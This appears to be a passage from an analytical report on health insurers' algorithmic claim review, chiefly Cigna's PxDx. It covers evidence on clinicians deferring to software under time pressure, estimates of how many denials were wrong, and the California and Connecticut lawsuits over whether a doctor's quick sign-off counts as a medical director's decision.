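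*Raising the Stakes* (2025) measured how long people took over diagnoses instead of limiting their time. Those who took longer had about three times the odds of sticking to a correct judgement when the AI was wrong, but they were also less likely to accept its correct advice. Among participants told to treat the task as high-stakes, the link between time and resisting wrong advice nearly disappeared. The study can't show that taking longer caused people to resist wrong advice, since some may have slowed down because they already had doubts.

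Experts sometimes decide within seconds. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists took an average of 21 seconds without AI and 13 seconds with it to decide whether to flag a mammogram exam. With AI, they raised fewer false alarms but also caught fewer of the cancers. They saw all four images at once, so everything they needed for the decision was on the screen.

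According to *Computed tomographic colonography*, radiologists may be able to read simple X-rays quickly with little loss of accuracy, but reading complex scans faster commonly leads to more errors. In claim review, comparing two codes is simple, but deciding whether an unusual patient needed a test can be complex, even if the bill looks the same as every other bill in the batch.

### Faster reviews at UnitedHealthcare

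*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. It covers how these insurers handled prior authorization in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. It focuses on post-acute care, such as time in a nursing home or rehabilitation hospital after a hospital stay.

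In spring 2021, a UnitedHealthcare committee considered two tools. One pointed the doctor or nurse to the most important evidence in a request and shortened reviews by six to ten minutes in internal testing. Members asked whether it could bias reviewers and were told that the reviewer had to verify the evidence. The other tool separated requests the company could approve automatically from those that needed human review. According to the committee's minutes, testing of this tool had produced "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more denials.

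UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for all prior authorization requests barely changed, from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022.

The documents do not establish that hurried reviewers were agreeing with a machine. According to the minutes, the extra denials came from evidence against approval that the original review had missed. If that is right, the tool made the reviews more accurate. The subcommittee's staff noted that clinicians still made the denials. The staff did not show that either tool caused the later rise, and UnitedHealthcare moved its post-acute care to another company, naviHealth, around the same time.

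Faster reviews with more denials could mean that the tool helped clinicians find good reasons to deny claims, or that clinicians stopped looking for reasons to approve them. To tell which, UnitedHealthcare would have had to check how many of the extra denials were correct.

The subcommittee's staff still worried that nurses and doctors "may face pressure to rubber-stamp" an algorithm's recommendations. CVS told them that its tools could not issue final denials. Its reviewers could see the tools' results but were "not directed to review those notes". Not directing reviewers to read the notes is weak protection, because people in an earlier experiment, described by Hua and colleagues, followed a computer's on-screen answers even when told to ignore them.

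### naviHealth's targets

naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, uses an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It does so by comparing the patient with a database of six million others. Casey Ross and Bob Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, found that naviHealth set its case managers a target based on these estimates. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) summarises their findings. Case managers had to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the predicted number of days, and naviHealth later narrowed this to 1%.

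The algorithm predicted a stay of 16.6 days for one patient. A 3% margin on that prediction is about 12 hours, and a 1% margin is about 4 hours. The Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* calls the 1% figure an "overall target", so case managers may have been able to offset a long stay with a short one. But according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, those who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal.

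The Association of Health Care Journalists reports that the doctors who reviewed cases, who were separate from the case managers, deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed more time. In records that Ross and Herman obtained, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day prediction two days before the company issued a payment denial. The medical director also gave another reason, that the patient had recovered enough to leave.

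A naviHealth spokesperson said the model was not used to make coverage determinations, according to The Hospitalist. The company also repeatedly told STAT that the model was only a guide. In a follow-up letter to UnitedHealthcare, Blumenthal (2025), the subcommittee's senior Democrat, acknowledged that insurers say they do not give such technologies final authority over denials.

The company's answer may be true, but it does not address the pressure on its employees. An algorithm can influence a decision without final authority if the people using it can lose their jobs for departing from its predictions.

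naviHealth's target rewarded agreement directly, however long a review took, whereas Day's at Cigna rewarded speed. Laboratory experiments are a poor guide to either kind of pressure, since participants don't risk their jobs. Swaroop and colleagues even paid a bonus to the best performers, which gave people a reason to catch the AI's mistakes.

### How far the results apply to Cigna

The experiments apply best to work like Day's. She received a recommendation, had the patient's records and was expected to decide in a few minutes. Time pressure probably makes reviewers in that position accept more wrong recommendations, but the size of the increase is very uncertain. Results ranged from no detectable change to an increase of 18 percentage points.

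These studies are a poorer guide to PxDx, where the doctor reportedly saw no patient record. Rosbach's pathologists had only ten seconds, but they could look at the tissue during that time. The face-matching experiment is the nearest parallel, because participants could no longer see the photographs when the system gave its answer. But they had already seen the faces and formed an opinion.

The time limits are closer to the review times in PxDx. The shortest limit, two seconds per case, is between the disputed 1.2-second average and the roughly ten seconds per claim that Cigna's busiest signer could have spent at most during normal working hours.

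Rosbach and colleagues point out that working under a countdown, as in their experiment, is different from working through a queue. A doctor with a long queue can spend five minutes on one odd case and hurry through the rest. A ten-second countdown doesn't allow this, so the experiments may exaggerate the effect of time pressure. But doctors work through a queue all day, and the participants in Swaroop's experiments worked for only 20 minutes.

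The advice in the experiments was also wrong unusually often, in 8% of cases in the face-matching study and 40% in the alien puzzles, counting second-best medicines as wrong. If the PxDx list were wrong for one claim in 100, a doctor signing batches of 50 would encounter an average of one mistake every two batches. People who rarely see mistakes may stop looking for them, although there would also be fewer to miss.

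Averages from experiments may also be a poor guide to the few doctors who signed most of the PxDx denials. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who accepted a lot of flawed AI advice in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too. Only those who accepted less of it were more accurate than the AI alone. If doctors differ in the same way, how many flawed denials were caught would have depended heavily on the habits of those few.

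## How many of the denials were wrong

The best-documented PxDx denial that an independent doctor later reversed was for Nick van Terheyden's $350 blood test. ProPublica reported that the medical director who signed it denied about 60,000 claims in one month. Nobody outside Cigna knows how many of those other denials were also wrong.

### What van Terheyden's case can show

By the time Cigna's first denial letter arrived in early 2022, the test had confirmed van Terheyden's deficiency and his doctor had recommended supplements. Cigna still rejected his appeal because its criteria required an earlier documented deficiency, which is circular reasoning for a first test.

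The criterion makes more sense for repeat tests, which track whether a known deficiency is improving. Under Cigna's current policy, a patient having a first test has to qualify another way, for example by having osteoporosis. But an untreated deficiency can cause osteoporosis, so a patient whose doctor catches the problem early is less likely to qualify.

The outside doctor who read van Terheyden's medical record in June found the test "medically necessary and appropriate", although Cigna could argue that van Terheyden's own doctor might have recommended supplements, which are cheap, without testing. The reviewer, from the independent medical review company MCMC, wrote that van Terheyden was "at risk of bone fracture" without supplements.

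The reviewer also noted that the test "confirms the diagnosis of Vit-D deficiency", which van Terheyden's doctor could not have known when ordering it. A test can be worth doing even if the result is normal, so its necessity should depend on what the doctor knew beforehand, which in this case was that van Terheyden had persistent bone pain. A patient with the same pain and a normal result might have lost the same appeal. Patients whose tests found something may therefore be more likely to win appeals, even if their doctors had no better reason to order the tests.

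The case shows that a wrong denial can get past the software, the doctor who signs it and the doctor who hears the first appeal. It can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because van Terheyden is a physician who pursued a $350 bill through two rounds of appeal, and reporters tend to choose cases that show a problem clearly.

The California lawsuit adds little evidence about how many denials were wrong. By August 2026, the *Joint Stipulation* named only two plaintiffs. One is Samantha Dababneh, whose vitamin D test may well have fallen outside Cigna's policy. The other, Randall Rentsch, alleged that Cigna refused to pay for four spinal injections for a pinched nerve in 2016 and 2017. Cigna (2024) answered in its motion to dismiss that he had not identified any plan terms that made the denials incorrect.

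Counting complaints would not give a reliable estimate of the error rate either. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that three of the six plaintiffs in this case lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Complaints from the general public would be even harder to sort.

### What counts as wrong

A denial can follow Cigna's list of codes and still be a mistake, either because the clinic left an accepted diagnosis off the bill or because the patient had a good clinical reason that the list does not include.

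For patients, the most useful test of a denial is whether the plan would owe payment if someone read the full medical record. Both kinds of denial could be wrong by that test, even though the software worked as Cigna intended. Cigna might prefer to count a denial as wrong only if the bill itself showed an accepted diagnosis, which would give a much lower figure.

### The letter from Congress

On 16 May 2023, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, wrote to Cigna about PxDx. She had no appeal figures for PxDx, so she used figures from Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans. According to ProPublica, members of those plans appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorization, and about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned.

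She wrote that if Cigna's commercial plans were similar, PxDx was leading to "policyholders paying out-of-pocket for medical care that should be covered". The one-in-five figure covers requests made before treatment, which PxDx does not handle, though it appears as a share of "denied claims" in Becker's *Insurance commissioners eye Cigna following report of physicians denying claims*.

Rodgers asked Cigna for its internal memos on whether PxDx was legal and for the number of claims denied through PxDx, in total and by each medical director. She also asked how often patients appealed those denials and how often they won. The appeal figures would have made the Medicare Advantage comparison unnecessary.

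Cigna said the same day that it welcomed the chance to "fully explain our PxDx process to regulators". It also sent ProPublica four complaints about the original article, none of which included an appeal rate or an overturn rate. Cigna may have answered the letter privately, but neither it nor the committee appears to have published an answer. There is no public sign of a committee report or hearing on PxDx.

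Newer figures from the same source are unlikely. Cigna's chief executive, David Cordani, told another House committee that the company does "not currently offer comprehensive medical coverage in Medicare or Medicaid" (*Written Testimony of David Cordani*, 2026).

### Whether Medicare Advantage is a fair comparison

Rodgers qualified her argument with "if these figures are at all illustrative", and there are good reasons to doubt that they are. Patients and doctors have a strong reason to appeal when prior authorization is refused, because the patient may go without an operation or a scan. A PxDx denial usually concerns a few hundred dollars for care the patient has already had. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, which is a quarter of the Medicare Advantage rate.

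The overturn rate could be higher or lower. PxDx doctors reportedly saw no medical records, so an appeal that included them would give Cigna much more new information than an appeal of a denial by a doctor who had already read them. That would tend to produce more reversals.

But a clinic that used the wrong code can correct the bill without appealing. If most of the obvious mistakes are fixed that way, a larger share of appeals will involve patients whose condition really is not on Cigna's list. Cigna's doctors may be reluctant to overrule the policy in those cases, as van Terheyden's first appeal suggests.

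The Medicare Advantage figures therefore make it plausible that many PxDx appeals would succeed, but they are weak evidence for 80% or any other particular rate.

### The range that appeals leave open

Even an accurate overturn rate would reveal little about the denials that nobody appealed. Suppose that 5% of the 300,000 denials led to appeals, as Cigna had estimated, and that Cigna or an outside reviewer overturned 80% of those:

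- 15,000 denials appealed (5% of 300,000)
- 12,000 of those overturned (80% of 15,000)
- 3,000 upheld
- 285,000 never appealed

If every denial that went unchallenged was correct, 12,000 of the 300,000 were wrong, or 4%. If every one of them was wrong, the total is 297,000, or 99%. The appeal figures are consistent with any share in between:

lowest share wrong = appeal rate × overturn rate

highest share wrong = lowest share + share never appealed

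The table shows the range under other assumptions. The lowest appeal rate comes from *Veinbergs v. Cigna Corporation et al*, another lawsuit over PxDx, in which the plaintiffs allege that roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal denied claims. The plaintiffs took the figure from KFF, whose more recent data for HealthCare.gov plans also show a rate below 1%.

| Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Lowest share wrong | Highest share wrong |
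|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% (Medicare Advantage) | 80% | 16% | 96% |
| 5% (Cigna's estimate) | 80% | 4% | 99% |
| 5% (Cigna's estimate) | 20% | 1% | 96% |
| 0.2% (Veinbergs complaint) | 80% | 0.16% | 99.96% |

The gap between the lowest and highest possible share of wrong denials always equals the share of denials that nobody appealed. If 5% of denials are appealed, the gap is 95 percentage points, whatever the overturn rate. Knowing exactly how often PxDx appeals succeed would shift the range slightly but would not narrow it.

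The calculation also assumes that every appeal reached the right answer. According to the outside reviewer, Van Terheyden's first appeal reached the wrong one. If Cigna wrongly upheld some of the other denials too, the highest possible share of wrong denials is closer to 100%.

Quoting the 4% as Cigna's minimum error rate would be a mistake, because it combines a forecast from a Cigna corporate document with an overturn rate from a different kind of insurance. Nobody has published the actual figure for either. Quoting the 99% would be equally unfair, because it is correct only if nearly every unchallenged denial was wrong, including those for cosmetic chemical peels.

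### Who appeals

The likely error rate depends on how much more often wrongly denied patients appeal than correctly denied ones. If both groups appeal equally often, the appealed denials are in effect a random sample of all denials, and an 80% overturn rate means that about 80% of all denials were wrong. If only patients with good cases appeal, the share could be far lower.

For each possible error rate, the next table shows how often each group would have to appeal to produce the 5% appeal rate and the 80% overturn rate. This again assumes that every appeal is decided correctly.

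| Denials that are wrong | Wrongly denied patients who appeal | Correctly denied patients who appeal | Ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4% | 100% | 1.0% | 96 |
| 10% | 40% | 1.1% | 36 |
| 30% | 13% | 1.4% | 9 |
| 50% | 8% | 2.0% | 4 |
| 80% | 5% | 5.0% | 1 |

The error rate would be 4% only if every wrongly denied patient appealed, which is not believable. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, told ProPublica that patients "will grumble but still write a check", and he and other former employees said that Cigna knew this. Some patients with good cases would also not appeal because they left the matter to their clinic or never received a bill.

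Wrongly denied patients are probably more likely to appeal than correctly denied ones, however. A patient whose doctor calls the denial a mistake has more reason to appeal than one who had a cosmetic treatment and half expected to pay for it. But many patients cannot tell whether a denial is correct, particularly when the letter cites a list of codes, so a ratio of 36 between the two groups' appeal rates seems implausible. A ratio of 4 or 9 seems more plausible, and would put the error rate at 30% to 50%.

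That conclusion would be alarming if 80% were the overturn rate for PxDx denials. If the rate were 20%, a ratio of 4 would imply that about 6% of the denials were wrong. Nobody has published the PxDx overturn rate, so the argument shows only that the error rate is probably well above the minimum consistent with the appeal figures.

Successful resubmissions would also be useful evidence, since appeal figures do not include them. If clinics had corrected the code on 10% of the denials and Cigna had then paid, that would be 30,000 more patients whose tests the policy apparently covered. This count could overstate the number of wrong denials, because a clinic that knows which codes Cigna accepts may choose one that only loosely fits the patient.

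### Cigna's replies on harm to patients

In its fact sheet, Cigna in effect argues that even a mistaken PxDx denial does patients little harm, because the clinic can resubmit the claim with a new code, the patient has already had the care, and in-network providers should not bill the patient for it.

Resubmission helps only patients who have an accepted condition and a clinic willing to correct the bill. That willingness may depend on who would lose money. A clinic in Cigna's network that cannot bill the patient must fix the claim or absorb the cost. A clinic outside the network can usually bill the patient, so it has less reason to spend time correcting the code. Resubmission is therefore probably least reliable for patients who would otherwise have to pay the bill themselves.

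A PxDx denial is less dangerous than a refusal of prior authorization because the patient has already had the care, but it may still keep patients from getting care they need later. Someone who has just paid $350 for a blood test may refuse the follow-up test, and a clinic that keeps losing money on a test may stop offering it. There are no public figures on how often PxDx denials have had these effects.

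Cigna's claim about patients' bills became weaker over time. In a statement Becker's carried in May 2023, the company said in-network patients would pay nothing extra after a denial. By July, it said in-network providers "should not" bill patients and "most individuals" would pay nothing extra. The later wording is more accurate, because a rule against billing does not stop every clinic from sending a bill, and a patient who does not know the rule may pay it.

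Cigna's 2014 presentation on adding the nerve test to PxDx also listed a "potential for increased out of pocket costs", according to ProPublica. This does not contradict the statement that "most" patients paid nothing, which would be true even if providers had charged patients for 100,000 of the 300,000 denied claims.

The people most exposed are therefore those who used a provider outside the network, those whose in-network provider billed them anyway, and those with a good reason for the test that Cigna's list does not include. Van Terheyden received a bill, so he belonged to at least one of these groups, but ProPublica does not say whether the laboratory was in Cigna's network.

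A denial could be wrong even if the patient never received a bill, because the clinic would go unpaid for care that the plan had promised to cover.

### What would settle the error rate

The percentages Cigna has published for PxDx show what share of claims it paid or denied, not what share of the denials were wrong.

The best evidence would come from an independent review of a random sample of perhaps 1,000 PxDx denials, including any that Cigna later reversed. Doctors in the relevant specialties would use the full medical record for each claim to decide whether the plan owed payment. They would judge each test by what the treating doctor knew when ordering it. They would not be told what Cigna had decided, and mixing in some claims that Cigna had paid would help keep them from guessing.

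A sample of 1,000 denials would be large enough. If the doctors found that 100 of them were wrong, the error rate for all 300,000 would probably be between 8% and 12%. The 15,000 appeals in the earlier example would leave a range of 95 percentage points, because patients decided for themselves whether to appeal.

Missing records would be the main practical difficulty. If clinics did not send records for 200 of the 1,000 patients, the result would be uncertain by another 20 percentage points. The doctors would also disagree about some patients, so at least two should read each file. The doctors should report separately how many patients met Cigna's policy and how many met only the plan's broader definition of medical necessity, since Cigna and its critics disagree about which standard applies.

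At $300 a file, reading each file once would cost about $300,000, an eighth of what Cigna expected to save each year by adding just the nerve test to its list. Cigna could therefore afford to check the list this way, and may have done so internally.

There appears to be no public re-review of PxDx denials, and no public data on how often they were appealed, overturned or resubmitted. Wider reporting rules for insurers could supply some of these counts. In their April 2026 report *Denied*, Democrats on the House Education and Workforce Committee accuse the Trump administration of blocking basic transparency requirements on claim denials. But even with counts of denials and appeals, the range of possible error rates would stay just as wide unless someone also examined the denials that patients did not appeal.

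The California lawsuit could produce better evidence. The documents Cigna has handed over may include appeal results or internal audits, and the plaintiffs' experts could ask for a sample of patient files. In the *Joint Stipulation*, the two sides proposed to finish questioning each other's experts and exchanging evidence by 14 April 2027. An earlier order scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027.

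The case may also end without establishing an error rate. The plaintiffs argue that they were entitled to a doctor's review whatever its result, and a court could rule on that claim without finding out how many of the 300,000 denials a proper review would have changed.

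## What the law requires of the doctor who signs

Only one court appears to have ruled on whether a medical director who signs a PxDx denial has actually made the decision. On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the idea that an algorithm can decide a claim "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He was deciding only whether the California lawsuit could continue, so he assumed the plaintiffs' description of PxDx was true. Cigna disputes that description, and the court has not yet heard the evidence.

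### The rules in dispute

The California plaintiffs rely on four rules, none of which sets a minimum time for reviewing a claim.

One requirement comes from the plaintiffs' own health plans. According to the *Third Amended Class Action Complaint*, Cigna's policies promise determinations of medical necessity "by a Medical Director". In its motion to dismiss, Cigna cited another passage that allows the method of deciding medical necessity to "vary" with the kind of service. The two passages are compatible if a medical director may decide simple claims by a quick method. Neither establishes how much the doctor must do for the decision to count as the doctor's own.

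Under ERISA, the federal law on employer plans, a company that decides claims is a fiduciary, which means that it must act in the members' interests and follow the plan's terms. Cigna did not dispute that it was acting as a fiduciary. If it broke its promise that a medical director would make the decision, it also breached its fiduciary duty.

The plaintiffs also argue that Cigna's use of PxDx deprived them of the "full and fair review" that ERISA guarantees. Cigna replies that this guarantee applies only after a denial, when the member appeals. The federal claims rule supports Cigna because it does not require a health professional to take part until the appeal. To challenge the first denial, the plaintiffs rely heavily on the wording of their plans, so workers whose plans do not mention a medical director would have a weaker case.

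California's insurance regulations require insurers to conduct a "thorough, fair and objective" investigation of each claim. This is the only one of the four rules that sets a standard for the quality of the review. The plaintiffs also argued that Cigna had promised such a review with the words "we've got you covered" on its website. Cigna answered that a slogan is not a promise to pay a particular claim. Drozd did not discuss this standard in his order, because the plaintiffs needed only one valid theory for their state-law claim and he found a different one valid.

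Section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", to deny a request for care as medically unnecessary. The section's reference to "requests for authorization" probably does not help Cigna, whose PxDx system handles bills for care that patients have already had. The phrase sounds like prior authorization, but the section as a whole also covers requests that providers make after treatment.

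### The lawsuits over PxDx

Patients filed at least five proposed class actions over PxDx within a year of ProPublica's article.

| Case | Federal court | Filed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kisting-Leung | Eastern California | July 2023 | Active in August 2026 |
| Veinbergs | Southern California | August 2023 | Apparently over by May 2025 |
| Van Pelt | Connecticut | August 2023 | Withdrawn in November 2023 |
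| Snyder | Connecticut | November 2023 | Active in August 2026 |
| Sachs | Connecticut | March 2024 | Apparently over by May 2025 |

Several plaintiffs had trouble showing that PxDx was used in their denials. Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley brought the first case. Smiley dropped out that October, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, and Cigna said one of the two had never been its customer. Cigna's records later indicated that Kisting-Leung's denials had not gone through PxDx, although the case is still named after her.

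Andrew Sachs, a Nevada resident, made similar allegations in Connecticut. Cigna responded that his complaint appeared to concern only prior authorization, which PxDx does not handle (BenefitsPRO, 2024). Cigna also won a case brought by a man who eventually conceded that PxDx had not reviewed his claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* (2025). But the judge ruled against him mainly because he had left the plan and sued too late.

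According to Healthcare Dive, the second suit, filed in Connecticut in late August 2023, was almost identical to the first. This was apparently Van Pelt. It is unclear how the Veinbergs and Sachs cases ended. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* of May 2025, lawyers for both sides in Kisting-Leung listed Snyder as the only other active case they knew of.

Cigna asked the Connecticut court to dismiss the Snyder case in March 2024, according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023). No ruling on that request appears to be public. The judge has evidently not dismissed the whole case, since the two sides were still arranging to question witnesses in August 2026.

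A Cigna shareholder also sued the company in a Delaware court in September 2023, seeking access to its records to look for mismanagement. BenefitsPRO mentions the suit but not its outcome.

### Which patients could sue

By the time Drozd ruled, the California case had six plaintiffs and three claims. In the benefits claim, the plaintiffs asked for payment of the denied bills. In the fiduciary claim, they alleged that Cigna had broken its duties under ERISA by using PxDx. They brought the third claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over business practices that violate other laws.

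| Plaintiff | Benefits claim | Fiduciary claim | California claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kisting-Leung | Dismissed | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| Thornhill | Dismissed | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| Bredlow | Dismissed | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| Rentsch | Dismissed | Survived | Dismissed |
| Dababneh | Dismissed | Survived | Survived |
| Abbas | Dismissed | Survived | Survived |

Kisting-Leung, Cristina Thornhill and Amanda Bredlow lost the second and third claims because they had no standing. To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs an injury that the disputed conduct caused. Cigna submitted a sworn statement from Julie Kessel, one of its medical officers, that every PxDx denial leads to a separate letter to the patient and the provider. She had found no such letters for these three.

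The plaintiffs called her statement speculation because she had used words like "typically", but they offered no evidence against it. Cigna (2024) argued in a reply brief that the lack of contrary evidence settled the matter, and Drozd agreed. The plaintiffs had also alleged that Cigna routinely conceals its use of PxDx, which would explain the missing letters, but they had no evidence for that either.

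Kisting-Leung and Bredlow also claimed harm because they would have paid less for their insurance, or chosen another insurer, if they had known about PxDx. This theory could in principle apply even to members who never had a claim denied, because they would still have paid for a doctor's review that Cigna did not intend to provide. Cigna responded that neither woman had stated how much she overpaid or when. Drozd's order does not discuss the theory, and treats the two women's standing as depending on whether PxDx had denied their claims.

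Drozd looked at evidence on this one issue, using the standard for summary judgment, a ruling that decides a claim without a trial. That may be why InsuranceNewsNet called the whole order a partial summary judgment. On the other issues, he considered only whether the plaintiffs' allegations, if true, would amount to a violation. A judge at that stage does not decide who is right, as Courthouse News explained.

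Kessel's statement could also cause trouble for Cigna. Henry Norwood, a lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that a patient who has a PxDx letter can use it to prove that Cigna used the process. If Cigna kept copies, it should also be able to identify every potential class member.

Randall Rentsch lost two of his legal claims because of a letter from 2016. His plan gave him three years to sue for benefits, and California law gave him four to sue for unfair competition. Cigna denied the last of his insurance claims in 2018, and he joined a lawsuit that began in 2023. He said he had learned about PxDx only from ProPublica, but the judge noted that the letter had mentioned it.

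The fiduciary claim survived because ERISA has its own time limit, which can depend on when a person had "actual knowledge" of the violation. Receiving a letter that mentions PxDx does not prove that Rentsch knew what PxDx was.

### Why pushing the button was not enough

Cigna defended the sign-off by quoting the plaintiffs' own complaint. The plaintiffs had alleged that medical directors were not involved in reviewing claims, but also that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny claims in batches. Cigna argued that if doctors were denying the claims, then medical directors were making the decisions, as the plans required.

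Health plans often give the insurer discretion to interpret their terms. A court will then overrule the insurer's interpretation only if the insurer abused that discretion, for instance by contradicting the plan's plain language. Drozd assumed, without deciding, that these plans gave Cigna discretion. He still ruled against Cigna, holding that its reading conflicted with the plain meaning of a determination by a medical director.

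He compared the dispute to an older case about disability insurance, in which a plan paid benefits to workers who could not perform "each and every" duty of their job. Read literally, that wording could exclude anyone still able to do one trivial task, so almost nobody would qualify. Cigna's reading causes a similar problem. If a click is enough, a doctor who knew nothing about the claim could fulfill the plan's promise, and the patient would gain nothing from it.

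This reasoning is persuasive for the process the plaintiffs describe. But Cigna describes a different one, in which the doctor checks the basic claim information and agrees or disagrees. Drozd did not have to decide whether that would be enough. He also did not address the passage about procedures that "vary". That passage is probably Cigna's best textual argument, since a plan could sensibly allow a simpler review for a vitamin D test than for surgery.

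With this order, Cigna has lost the argument about what the plan means, at least before this judge, so to win it would probably have to prove that its doctors did more than click. In its formal answer to the complaint, filed a few weeks later, Cigna denied that any of its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims had violated ERISA.

The hardest case would be a doctor who spent ten seconds reading each line on the screen and never disagreed. That doctor did more than push a button, but the software had already checked the codes, and the order gives no test for whether the doctor made the decision.

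### How the speed mattered

Outside his summary of the complaint, Drozd mentions the average of 1.2 seconds per claim only in his analysis of the California claim, not in his ruling on the plan terms. Cigna had again argued that its doctors made the decisions, and Drozd did not accept this, partly because of the speed. He wrote that, on the plaintiffs' account, a doctor working that fast "cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm".

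Cigna's dispute over the 1.2-second figure therefore matters more to the California claim than to the fiduciary one. If Cigna proved that its doctors averaged 20 seconds, the judge would have to reconsider whether they could oversee the software. The plan would still require a medical director to decide, and a doctor who spent 20 seconds agreeing with a list might not have met that requirement.

He treated the speed as evidence about who made the decision. He did not suggest how long a review should take, and the order sets no minimum time. A court could reach the same conclusion about a slow review if, for example, the screen gave the doctor no way to reject a denial.

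Cigna also argued that ERISA overrides the California claim. ERISA overrides most state laws that relate to employer plans, but not those that regulate insurance. To count as insurance regulation, a law must be aimed at insurers and substantially affect the bargain between them and the people they insure. Drozd held that section 1367.01(e) does both. The section affects the bargain because Californians can no longer accept medical necessity decisions by an unlicensed person or a machine in return for a lower premium. He added that requiring a doctor's review probably leads insurers to pay more claims, citing the allegation that PxDx let Cigna deny claims it had previously paid.

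This exception generally does not help workers in self-funded plans, and it is not settled who funded the plaintiffs' plans. If a plan is self-funded, its members may have to rely on the fiduciary claim alone.

### What the plaintiffs could win

No plaintiff is still suing directly for payment of a denied bill. Drozd dismissed the benefits claim for all six because none had identified a plan term that covered the particular test or treatment. Kisting-Leung had quoted Cigna's coverage policy instead of her plan, and the others had cited only a general promise to pay for "covered health services". Drozd gave them 21 days to fix the complaint, but they chose to proceed with their remaining claims.

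He also mentioned a remedy the plaintiffs had not requested. Under a 2023 appeals court decision about United Behavioral Health, a court can order an insurer to reprocess a claim if the insurer applied the wrong standard and the patient might qualify under the right one. Reprocessing seems well suited to PxDx, since patients would get the doctor's review they say they missed without first having to prove that they qualify. But it is a remedy for the benefits claim, which the plaintiffs have given up, and the appeals court refused to allow it under the fiduciary provision in the United Behavioral Health case.

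An injunction ordering Cigna to change how it handles claims clearly remains available. The plaintiffs also want Cigna to hand over money it gained through PxDx, but Drozd did not decide whether they could have it. He cited earlier rulings that ERISA's fiduciary provision usually does not let courts order payment of an overdue debt. The plaintiffs could therefore win the fiduciary claim and change Cigna's practice without getting any of their own bills paid. An injunction would achieve less if Cigna has already stopped using PxDx, and its recent filings do not make clear whether it has.

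Cigna described the ruling more favourably in the *Joint Scheduling Report*, where its lawyers wrote that the court had found nothing in the plans that required coverage of the plaintiffs' claims or prohibited a system like PxDx. The first part is close to what Drozd held, but the second is not. He let the fiduciary claim continue because using PxDx, as the plaintiffs describe it, would violate the promise of a decision by a medical director.

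### Whether the denials are alike enough for a class

The plaintiffs want to represent everyone whose claim under an ERISA plan Cigna denied through PxDx, and a separate class of people denied in California. The court first has to certify each class, which means deciding that the members' cases are similar enough to try together.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report*, the plaintiffs argued that Cigna applied one policy and one process to all of these claims, and committed the same wrong each time by denying the claim without an individual decision by a physician.

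Cigna replied that the claims differ in ways that matter:

- Each procedure has its own coverage policy, so the reason for denial varies.
- Some members appealed and others did not, although many plans require an appeal before a lawsuit.
- Patients who used in-network providers should not have received a bill, while those who went outside the network may have received one and may have paid it.

Which side is right depends largely on whether the court counts the missing review or the lost money as the injury. If it is the missing review, a patient with a chemical peel and a patient with a vitamin D test suffered the same injury, even if a careful doctor would have denied the first claim and approved the second. If it is the lost money, someone would have to find out which patients paid, how much, and whether the plan owed it. Dismissing the benefits claim may therefore have made a class easier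 to certify, since the remaining ERISA claim is about the review process.

Many members never appealed, which is a more awkward problem. Cigna says neither Samantha Dababneh nor Rentsch appealed before suing. The plaintiffs argue that an appeal would have been futile because Cigna hid the true reason for the denials, but both had letters mentioning PxDx. Drozd dismissed the benefits claim on other grounds, so he did not have to resolve this issue.

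Differences between plans could also divide the class, because a member whose plan does not promise a decision by a medical director cannot complain that Cigna broke that promise. Cigna's exhibits suggest that this may not be a large problem. Cigna quoted the same sentence about varying procedures from the plans of five employers, including Volkswagen and the homebuilder Lennar. If employers commonly adopted Cigna's standard text, the sentence about medical directors is probably common too.

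Cigna has won a similar argument before. In a case about alleged overcharging for medical equipment, it argued that the court would need to examine each health plan and its contract with the company. The judge refused to certify a class because of the "variety of potential outcomes" among its members, according to the Becker's article *Cigna beats class-action bid alleging it overcharged for medical equipment*. PxDx also spans many plans, but the plaintiffs can point to a single process that applied to all of them.

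The decision matters because few people would sue individually over a bill of a few hundred dollars. I. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, told The Hospitalist that Supreme Court rulings have made it harder to get class actions approved, but that if this one succeeds, the pressure on Cigna to settle "becomes enormous". ProPublica's figures for early 2022 amount to 1.8 million PxDx denials a year, so paying even $100 for each would cost Cigna $180 million for every year the class covers.

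### What has happened since the order

The California and Connecticut plaintiffs have been gathering evidence together. Under a March 2026 agreement, Cigna's witnesses testify once for both cases. According to the *Joint Stipulation*, the California lawyers listed 23 topics on which Cigna's corporate representatives had to testify and named ten other people they wanted to question. By late August, they had nearly 2.1 million pages of Cigna's documents and had questioned eight of its witnesses.

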